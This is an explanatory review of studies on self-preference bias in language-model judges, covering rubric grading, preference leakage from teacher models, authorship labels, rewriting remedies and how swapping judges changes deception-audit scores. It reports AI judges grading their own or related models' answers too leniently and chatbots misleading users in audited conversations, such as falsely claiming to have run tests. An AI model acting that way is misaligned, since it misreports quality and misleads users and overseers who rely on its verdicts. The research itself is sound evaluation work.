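Vague questions such as "which answer is better?" leave plenty of room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria remove the bias by having twelve judges decide whether an answer met individual criteria. In one experiment, the criteria were instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. In another, the judges read code and predicted whether it would pass particular tests.

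The researchers used an answer key to identify the criteria each answer had failed, then counted how often the judge passed the answer on those criteria anyway. They divided a judge's rate of these errors on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated model families. A generally lenient judge has a high error rate on both, so general leniency largely cancels out, and a ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient towards its own answers.

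On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On code, eight were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the largest ratio, about 20. It passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. Much of that gap could arise because GPT-5's programs fail in subtler ways that any judge would find harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. Some judges showed no such tendency on code, including two of the three Gemma models and Qwen3 235B.

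HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria, shows how much this can change a benchmark score. It has no answer key, so the study used a majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, the study found that Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many out of 100. The study's headline figure of up to 10 points comes from this result, but few people would choose a model this small as a judge. GPT-5's bonus of 4.6 points is more relevant to current practice and large enough to reorder closely matched models. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself no bonus, and both Llama judges and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less likely to overlook their own failures than those of unrelated models.

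Some HealthBench criteria describe a fault, such as being too wordy, and answers with that fault lose points. Judges' leniency towards themselves was reliably but only slightly stronger on these criteria, which multiplied the extra odds of a lenient error by 1.08. The subject of the criterion had a larger effect, with a multiplier of about 2.2 for emergency referrals.

Honesty criteria often describe a fault too, for example "the answer denies something the model knows to be true". A judge that errs leniently on such a criterion misses a lie. Honesty benchmarks are therefore probably somewhat exposed to the same problem, but Pombal and colleagues did not test honesty, and an 8% increase in the odds would rarely matter by itself.

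In one of their comparisons, which used the simple instructions, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against criteria. The lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured in pairwise contests may therefore be larger than those in an honesty benchmark that labels each answer separately.

### Deserved preference and plain error

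One reason to doubt that judges favour themselves unfairly is that strong models often do give the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The judges that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, but they were also better at picking the correct answer. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct.

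This explains most of the self-preference of strong models, but not their preference for their own wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge when it had made a mistake and the other model had not. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and found it more often in stronger models, although those models made fewer mistakes.

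Even these votes may come from a factual error rather than bias. Suppose a judge gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and another model gives "Canberra". The judge makes the same mistake when it votes, so it picks "Sydney" and would have done so whichever model had written it. A measure that counts a judge's votes for its own wrong answers will record this vote as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to remove such cases. They took the questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with a wrong or inferior one from a third model, keeping the competing answer the same. The judge then had no answer of its own to favour, but the question was just as hard for it. Self-preference is the extra probability that the judge chooses the bad answer when it wrote that answer.

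On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B, acting as a judge, gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning on average. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same chance, so only 0.3 points of self-preference remained. On the same test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance and other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19.3 points that not knowing the right answer does not explain.

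The researchers applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier experiments, including that of Chen and colleagues. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. The self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues found in news summaries disappeared, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

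Seven of eleven judges still favoured themselves on general knowledge, and the largest Qwen2.5 model did so in all three subjects with checkable answers. All three judges tested on TruthfulQA also kept a clear self-preference of 9.1 to 12.3 points. TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, but it is probably the closest of these tasks to what an honesty judge does.

The baseline may be flawed because the third model's wrong answer can differ from the judge's. A judge that answered "Sydney" may reject another model's "Melbourne" because the answers differ, and the baseline would count that as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only cases where the two wrong answers matched. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

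The original measure counted every vote a judge cast for its own inferior answer, so a judge that tossed a coin would have scored 50%. Most of what it counted was not evidence of favouritism, and removing it does little to establish the size of the real effect. The figure of 89.6% therefore does not show that judges are almost fair. The remainder on TruthfulQA is larger than any of the four lifts that Awuni and colleagues found by a different method, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

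This objection also applies to some of their results. A judge that cannot distinguish better answers from worse ones will split its support evenly, and the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%. The other judges gave Yi only 42.1% because they distinguished its weaker answers from the stronger ones. Yi's lift could therefore come from a poor judge rather than a biased one. Poor judging cannot explain the other three lifts, because those judges gave related models well over half, and random verdicts would have pulled the figures towards 50%. For the same reason, poor judging might explain the small self-preference of the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last in the medical study, but not that of GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked near the top.

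### Whether more capable judges are fairer

If judges favoured their own answers mostly because they were incompetent, better models would do it less. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) seemed to find this in *Beyond the Surface*. They measured bias as the share of contests a judge awarded to its own answers, minus the share a panel of three strong models from other families awarded to them. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. They concluded that larger models make fairer judges.

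But a judge that guesses will pick its own answer in about half of all comparisons, no matter how rarely that answer is better, so this measure makes a very weak judge look very biased. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original answers and their own baseline, the trend reversed.

| Qwen2.5 judge (billions of parameters) | Average chance it gave its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) |
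|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour overall, but more of those mistakes depended on who had written the answer. Anyone choosing a large model as a judge can usually expect more accurate verdicts, but the remaining errors are more likely to favour the judge itself.

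In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method on 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point, so that a fair judge would have little reason to prefer either. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its answers, to remove any general preference for a certain style. They also excluded any judge that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the difference was obvious.

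More capable models were often no less biased, and in some cases they were more biased. Several of the best models recognised quality well but still strongly preferred their own answers. The claim that the paired answers were equally good is the weak point. The two scoring models agreed only moderately on how to rank the answers (correlation 0.66). When three experts grouped answers of similar quality, their groupings matched the automatic pairing in 79.8% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

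Letting a judge reason at length before its verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but with the baseline of Roytburg and colleagues, the benefit was inconsistent and Qwen models favoured themselves more. In Pombal and colleagues' test with simple instructions, GPT-5 was no fairer to other models at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate when they raised its reasoning effort above the default, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

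## Why judges favour related models

A judge may favour a related model because the model's text is easy for it to predict, because the model was trained on text from the judge or one of the judge's relatives, or because the judge classifies the text as its own. More than one of these causes can affect the same score, and they need different remedies. For instance, hiding the tested models' names does not help if the judge is responding to a familiar style.

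### Familiar text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can therefore measure how familiar an answer is to a judge by running the judge on the answer and averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This average, called the log-probability per token, is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text was more predictable to the judge.

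In their study of four model families, Awuni and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token that the judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25, so the judge gave a typical token about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family.

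Predictability also accounted for much of the family preference. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, coming from a model in the judge's family raised an answer's log-odds of support by 0.299, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. When the researchers added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the family coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, a multiplier of about 1.12. The remaining preference was still larger than chance would plausibly produce.

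Familiarity statistically accounts for 61% of family preference, but Awuni and colleagues call the figure descriptive rather than causal. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the coefficients of other variables even if it is unrelated to them. Familiarity and preference could also share a common cause. For example, a developer might train all its models to write short, orderly answers and to rate such answers highly. A judge from that family would then find its relatives' answers predictable and also prefer them, but not because they were predictable. Familiar text may also be better in ways that the quality measures missed. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

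Pombal and colleagues found signs that familiarity does not fully explain this bias. They sorted answers by how predictable they were to each judge. If only predictability mattered, a judge should treat equally predictable texts alike, whether it or another model wrote them. But in the most predictable quarter of the programs, nine openly downloadable judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own work as in that of unrelated models. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical conversations, and simple instructions showed no self-preference. The test is rough because texts in the same quarter can still differ in predictability.

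Neither study graded answers for honesty. If familiarity does matter there, a judge should be most lenient towards evasions worded like its own writing. A model asked whether a product has a fault might reply that "the team continues to monitor performance". A judge that writes such sentences itself may treat this as an ordinary business answer, while another judge may see an attempt to mislead. The effect should be weaker in MASK, where the judge only reports which position an answer takes, than under a rubric based on overall impression. The effect should also depend on style rather than ownership, so an unrelated model that writes like the judge would benefit too.

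### Learning from a judge's text

In preference leakage, a judge overrates a student model because the judge is linked to the teacher model whose answers the student learned from. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without chat training, because that training might already have included other models' answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students with the same base model on their answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

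Let W(a,b) be the win rate that judge b gives to the student of teacher a. Let M(a) be the average win rate that this student receives from the two judges, a and b. The preference leakage score for the pair is:

½ × [(W(a,a) − M(a)) / M(a) + (W(b,b) − M(b)) / M(b)]

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner in 60% of contests against Gemini's student, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. Each student then has an average win rate of 50% across the two judges, but 60% from its own teacher. The score is 20%, because 60% is one fifth above 50%. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the difference in percentage points between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

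| Teachers, who also judge | Score with Mistral students (%) | Score with Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. The scores near zero don't show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are impartial, because the measure only detects disagreement between the two judges. If both judges preferred the same style, each would favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score would still be zero.

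Li and colleagues then varied the link between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Link between teacher and judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers; student trained on the same prompts | 19.3 |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers; student trained on different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
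| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8 |

In the two inheritance tests, one Mistral model learned from GPT-4o and then wrote the training answers for a second Mistral model. The second model never saw GPT-4o's text, but the leakage was almost as strong as before. An outsider would see a Mistral model with no apparent connection to OpenAI. Leakage was much weaker when the judge was a model related to the teacher, so a shared family name does not reliably indicate how strong the effect is.

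How the student learns also matters. The score was 23.6% when the student imitated answers written by the teacher, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers. It was −2.7% when the student had no training and only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with other training text, leakage increased with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up superficial habits, such as formatting, which the judge then rewards.

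Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. Among the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, it was higher for fairness than for completeness. Deciding whether an answer misleads someone seems closer to judging fairness than to checking a calculation, so honesty rubrics are probably fairly prone to leakage. If a teacher model habitually softens bad news, its student may learn to do the same, and a judge with the same habit may rate the student's answers as tactful when another judge would rate them as deceptive.

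These links are hard to detect from outside. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers; their accuracy was 41% to 53% when shown one answer and 30% to 52% when shown two. But a small text classifier was right 82.4% of the time when identifying which of the three teachers had trained a student, compared with about a third for guessing. A student's writing therefore contains traces of its teacher's, and a judge can respond to these without being able to identify their source. However, the classifier was trained on answers of known origin, which outsiders rarely have.

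Public leaderboards offer only weak evidence of leakage in practice. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the GPT-4 judge ranked one place higher. The comparison covers only four models, and the two leaderboards also differ in their questions and voters.

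Using separate judges for training and evaluation removes the most direct link between a model and its judge, but earlier links may remain. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used this design and called it "leakage-free", but acknowledged that the term covers only the experiment, not the models' pretraining data.

### Beliefs about who wrote the text

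The effect of believed authorship is hard to isolate in ordinary answers, because style and quality also vary with the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having judges assess sets of prepared sentences that the tested models had selected but not written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ideas for a story from the same 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times for a total of 300 sets. The wording gave no sign of which model had chosen a set, but a simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

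The same ten models then rated every set from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had chosen it. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. This apparent self-preference largely reflected differences in quality. It also depended on two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that gave nearly every set similar scores. After the researchers allowed for quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.181 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without those two. An analysis that kept all ten but let the effect vary between judges also found no clear average self-preference. Individual judges differed considerably, so an average near zero does not mean that each one was impartial.

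In the second experiment, the researchers matched sets that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "another" label, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges scored sets higher with the "own" label and lower with the "another" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with both labels, but the drop was smaller with the "own" label.

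Familiarity can't explain this shift, because the sets were identical under both labels. Chae and colleagues also take the first experiment as evidence against familiarity, since judges should have found their own choices the most familiar. That argument is weaker because all the models chose from the same sentences and the researchers shuffled their order, so a judge's own set need not have had a higher log-probability per token. A judge that favours predictable wording could easily have shown no self-preference in that experiment.

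In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked the answers to 200 of the study's questions twice, once without names and once with the real name of the model beside each answer. Self-preference fell by about 8% when the names were visible, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions (change −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), and every judge still favoured its own answers. The study concludes that hiding names does little to prevent self-preference.

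The difference in labels may be part of the explanation. "Your own selection" identifies the choice as the judge's own, but "GPT-5.6 Terra" does so only if the judge can recognise that name as its own. It may not be able to, since much of a model's training text predates its release.

Real names also carry reputations. If the name Claude Opus 5 makes every judge rank an answer higher, the study's measure of self-preference does not change, because it compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Shared reputations could make the judges' rankings more alike, which would slightly reduce self-preference, and the study did find a slight reduction.

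The tasks may matter as well. A list of story ideas contains few clear signs of quality, so a label can easily sway the score. The medical judges had eight full answers to compare, which gave them much more evidence of quality. Claude Opus 5 already ranked itself first nearly every time, which might explain why it did not favour itself more. But the Qwen judges had plenty of room to rank their answers higher and showed no clear change either. Marking one medical answer as "your own", without naming any model, would test whether the wording of the label matters.

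It's hard to predict whether labelling an answer as the judge's own would raise or lower its honesty score. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment on 90 research proposals after another model had evened out the writing style. The "own" label raised scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality, but lowered them for feasibility. A judge could likewise become more critical of an answer's honesty when told the answer was its own. If a benchmark's prompt instead labels every answer as coming from "another language model", the judge could score them all more harshly without changing their ranking.

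### Hiding names and rewriting answers

Hiding model names is easy and prevents the judge from reacting to an explicit label, but it does not remove the effects of familiar text or of habits learned from a teacher model. The judge may also still form beliefs about authorship, since it can sometimes recognise its own writing. On code, Pombal and colleagues found a self-preference ratio of 1.88 when a judge recognised the program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This is a correlation, and the judge might both claim a program as its own and pass it because it agrees with the solution.

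Rewriting the answers before grading could remove more of these cues. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same attractive or humorous style. The attractive style reduced the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training, from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the humorous style reduced Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. Some preference therefore remained even when both answers shared a style. These figures come from the measure that overstates weak judges' bias, so the reductions are more informative than the levels.

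Li and colleagues used a small Qwen model to remove the original style, formatting or wording from their students' answers. For the students of GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, to 9.8% for formatting and to 11.2% for wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it only fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% when either style or formatting was removed, and it barely changed for wording.

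Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried a much smaller change. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving reasons, and then judged pairs in which only one answer was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing just two of its words with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the correct answer. In a follow-up with four more judges, this raised accuracy by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither answer was theirs. Even after the change, three of the four follow-up judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

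The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. This made harmful self-preference worse. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with when both were in the same style. In another test, they attached the judge's reasoning to its rival's correct option, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct option, so style still mattered to them.

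A judge may choose its own answer because it agrees with the content, without favouring itself as the author. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of these judges and compared how often each chose its own wrong answers with how often it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to choose their own. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured itself, by 6.5 points. Much of the self-preference that remained after rewriting may therefore have come from judges' mistakes about which answer was right.

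Shared beliefs could affect honesty grading differently. If a tested model knows that a product is unsafe but says it is safe, a related judge with the same knowledge may be better placed to notice the lie. If both models mistakenly believe the product is safe, the judge would pass a false statement but would be right not to call it dishonest. An unrelated judge that knows better might label this honest mistake a lie. So a bias that makes a related judge worse at grading accuracy could sometimes make it better at grading honesty, although none of these experiments tested this.

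Rewriting answers is especially risky in an honesty benchmark because an answer's honesty can depend on its exact wording. "Visitors have come back with wonderful mammoth stories" is an evasion, but a rewriter could easily turn it into "Visitors have enjoyed seeing our mammoths", which is a lie and needs a different label. Even replacing "may" with "will" could change the correct label. People would need to check that the rewrites kept the original claims and hedges, and the rewriting model could introduce a familiar style of its own.

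Li and colleagues compared several remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, the judge. They measured bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose its student minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the other model. The bias was 17.8 percentage points without any remedy, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first. Adjusting the judge's output with the help of a separate set of examples, which corrects the verdicts without changing the answers, reduced the bias to 7.3 points, the only large improvement among the methods they tried.

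## What happens to deception scores when the judge changes

Most experiments on self-preference have graded helpfulness, correctness or style. Direct evidence on deception is scarcer and comes mainly from judge swaps, where a new judge regrades stored conversations. *ASSERT*, an audit by Microsoft researchers, includes the most informative swap. Three models each judged their own conversations and those of the other two, so the results can show whether a model scores better when it judges itself.

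### How the audit works

The audit tests whether a chatbot misleads its user over a conversation of up to six turns. A second model plays the user, following a short brief. Each brief is designed to draw out one of six kinds of deception, such as inventing a source or agreeing with a false claim, in one of four situations: the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official answer. There are five briefs for each of the 24 combinations, so each tested model has 120 conversations.

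The judge checks each conversation against a rubric of ten criteria. Six describe deceptive behaviour that should be absent, and four describe honest behaviour that should be present when the situation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty. The judge decides which criteria apply and whether the chatbot meets each one. A conversation is compliant only if it meets every criterion that applies. The reported rate is the share of compliant conversations, so a higher rate is better.

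The researchers define deception more broadly than MASK does. A statement counts as deceptive if it contradicts the scenario's facts or claims more certainty than they support, and if correcting it would plausibly change what the user believes or does. For example, "I ran the code and the tests passed" counts if the transcript shows that no code ran. Misleading omissions also count, and so can sincere mistakes, because the definition ignores the chatbot's intentions and beliefs. The judge therefore has to decide whether a hedge was clear enough, whether an omission left a false impression, and whether any of it mattered to the user.

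Small judging errors can add up, as in the ten-attempt version of MASK, because a faultless conversation fails if the judge wrongly fails it on even one criterion. The researchers point out that splitting a rubric into finer criteria can therefore lower a model's score even if its behaviour stays the same.

### Three judges, three rankings

The tested models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3. All three judges read the same stored conversations. The table shows the percentage that each judge found compliant, with averages calculated from the published figures.

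| Tested model | GPT-5.5 judge | Opus 4.7 judge | Grok 4.3 judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 | 85.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 | 71.3 |
| Average | 65.3 | 81.3 | 97.0 | 81.2 |

Each judge produces a different ranking. The GPT-5.5 judge ranks GPT-5.5 first, 18 points ahead of Opus, with Grok third. The Opus judge ranks Opus first, 17 points ahead of GPT-5.5, with Grok third. The Grok judge ranks Opus first, Grok second and GPT-5.5 third.

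The judges also differ greatly in severity. Out of 360 conversations, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 125 as non-compliant, the Opus judge 68 and the Grok judge 11. The Grok judge's ranking therefore means little. Its percentages correspond to about six flagged conversations for GPT-5.5, four for Grok and one for Opus, so a few different verdicts would reorder the models.

This makes it hard to say whether GPT-5.5 or Opus is more honest, because only the Grok judge is unrelated to both. Grok's third place is better supported. The Opus judge puts Grok 13 points behind GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.5 judge puts Grok 14 points behind Opus. In each case, the judge is unrelated to both models being compared.

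### The advantage of a model's own judge

A rough calculation can separate the own-judge effect from how harshly each judge scores and how well each model scores overall. It uses the audit's table and the additive score model that researchers use to measure family preference, but it does not appear in *ASSERT*. The calculation subtracts the judge's average and the tested model's average from each score, then adds back the overall average of 81.2. The result is how far the score is above or below what the two averages predict.

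- GPT-5.5 under its own judge: 82 − 65.3 − 85.7 + 81.2 = 12.2
- Opus 4.7 under its own judge: 97 − 81.3 − 86.7 + 81.2 = 10.2
- Grok 4.3 under its own judge: 97 − 97.0 − 71.3 + 81.2 = 9.9

The other six results range from −3.4 to −6.8. Every model does better than expected under its own judge and worse than expected under the other two.

These numbers understate the contrast because each own-judge score also raises the averages used to predict it. A direct comparison gives larger gaps. GPT-5.5 scores 25 points above the average of the other two models under its own judge and 2.5 points below that average under the other judges, a difference of 27.5 points. The difference is 23.0 points for Opus and 22.3 for Grok.

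On the same 120 Opus conversations, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43 and the Opus judge flagged 4. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But with only three models, the apparent effect of lineage could still be a coincidence. Of the six ways to pair three judges with three models, pairing each model with itself gives the highest total score, which would happen one time in six even if lineage had no effect.

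The Grok judge's scores are also so close to 100% that the averages predict an impossible 102% for Opus. Converting the percentages to log-odds helps because it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the own-judge results are still positive, at about 0.9 for GPT-5.5, 0.8 for Opus and 0.5 for Grok. These values correspond to multiplying the odds of a compliant verdict by about 2.6, 2.3 and 1.6.

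Grok's result is still the weakest of the three. A judge that passes nearly everything will score the worst model almost as high as the best, whether or not it favours that model, so distinguishing general leniency from self-preference requires a stricter judge.

The audit also can't show whether judges favour other models from the same developer, since it included only one model from each. Some of the tested models helped create the audit too. GPT-5.5 drafted the rubric, which the researchers then edited, and Grok 4.3 wrote the briefs and played the user. GPT-5.5's severity as a judge could come partly from reading a rubric based on its own draft more strictly than other judges do.

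### What the judges disagree about

Two judges can give a model similar scores while flagging mostly different conversations. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges gave GPT-5.5 scores of 82% and 80%, flagging 22 and 24 of its conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. If they had flagged the same numbers at random, both would have flagged about four of the same conversations. Their agreement was about 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

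The Opus judge flagged mild concessions under repeated pressure more often than the GPT-5.5 judge, which more often flagged literal factual errors. For example, if a user insists three times that a deadline has moved and the chatbot finally replies, "You may well be right," the Opus judge would be more likely to flag the reply. The GPT-5.5 judge would be more likely to flag a chatbot that misquoted a date from the supplied document without any pressure.

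To check whether the ten separate criteria were causing the disagreement, the researchers gave the judges the same definition of deception without the criteria and asked for one overall verdict. The deception score was then 84% with both the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges, and 99% with the Grok judge. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges still disagreed on 20 of the 120 conversations, down from 26. Fifteen of those 20 were original disagreements and five were new.

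The judges disagreed mostly about whether to flag a conversation at all. When the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges both flagged one, they largely agreed on which criteria it had failed. Even so, a developer could misjudge what to fix, because a model's apparent weak spot depended more on the judge than on the model. All three models did worst on false assertions under the GPT-5.5 judge, but on giving in to pressure over several turns under the Grok judge.

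A model could score well when it judges its own answers because it applies the same idea of deception in both roles. For example, if Anthropic trained Opus to maintain its position when challenged, Opus would make few concessions itself and object to them in other models. It could then give itself a good score without recognising its own text or preferring familiar wording.

The evidence for this is mixed. Under the Opus judge, GPT-5.5's main weakness was giving in to pressure, while Opus's was fabricated evidence. That fits the explanation, although it rests on only four flagged Opus conversations. The GPT-5.5 judge's results fit less well, because false assertions were the main weakness in GPT-5.5's conversations too.

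If shared standards are the cause, a more detailed rubric might help by stating exactly when a concession becomes deceptive. The researchers expect such a rubric to make judges agree more, but note that the agreement would partly reflect the rubric writers' own choices.

### Bargaining agents

Judges can also disagree about which of a single model's conversations are the most dishonest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargain as buyers and sellers, sometimes without access to all of the other side's information. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Fable and Zhipu's GLM each rated honesty in the same 640 trials. On a scale where 1 means two judges ranked the trials in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated, agreement on honesty ranged from 0.27 to 0.65, depending on the pair of judges and on whether they were rating the buyer or the seller.

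Opus 4.7, in the role of seller, was the least honest model in the study. On its 66 trials, GPT-5.2's ordering had essentially no relation to Fable's (0.02) or GLM's (0.00), but Fable and GLM agreed fairly well with each other (0.54). Fable comes from the same developer as Opus and GLM does not, so a shared developer doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 disagreed with both.

That doesn't rule out Fable favouring Opus, because a judge could add the same number of points to every Opus conversation and still rank them in the same order as GLM does. GPT-5.2 also had trouble following the instructions, adding an unrequested seller-honesty score in about 10% of the trials with an unaware seller.

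### Noise and other settings

Changing the judge matters only if scores move by more than they ordinarily vary. The Microsoft researchers measured that ordinary variation by repeating parts of their audit with the same design. They then changed one setting at a time, always testing GPT-5.5.

| What changed | Compliant conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| The same judge graded the same conversations five more times | 81 to 83 |
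| The models held new conversations from the same briefs, three times | 82 to 87 |
| The situation in the brief | 77 to 87 |
| The standard of evidence, from loose to strict | about 80 to above 90 |
| The simulated user, from Grok 4.3 to GPT-5.5 | 82 to above 90 |
| The judge | 80 to 95 |

The choice of judge had the largest effect on scores, and part of that effect may come from how much evidence each judge requires. Under the loose standard, the GPT-5.5 judge had to flag any plausible sign of deception. Under the strict one, it flagged only direct and unambiguous evidence. The strict standard brought the score this judge gave GPT-5.5 most of the way to the Grok judge's 95%. The Grok judge may therefore be lenient partly because it applies a stricter standard of evidence by default. Benchmark builders could reduce such differences by writing the standard into the rubric.

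The effect of the simulated user is harder to interpret because changing the user also changes the conversations. When GPT-5.5 replaced Grok as the user, it was also the chatbot and the judge. The higher score might mean that the chatbot behaved better, or that the user gave it fewer chances to fail. Swapping the judge would not show which is true, because the new judge would read the same conversations.

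Rubric scores are not always this unstable. When the researchers also tested whether models infer sensitive facts about people, such as their health or religion, no change they plotted, including a new judge, moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. For responses to people in crisis, how the model was prompted mattered most, with a difference of more than 30 points between the worst case and a more natural mixture of prompts.

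### Swaps that changed little

Changing the judge makes very little difference when the correct answers are known. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge. Their judge, GPT-5.4, only had to find each model's final answer and compare it with the answer key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten tested models, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade stored answers from every model except Sonnet itself.

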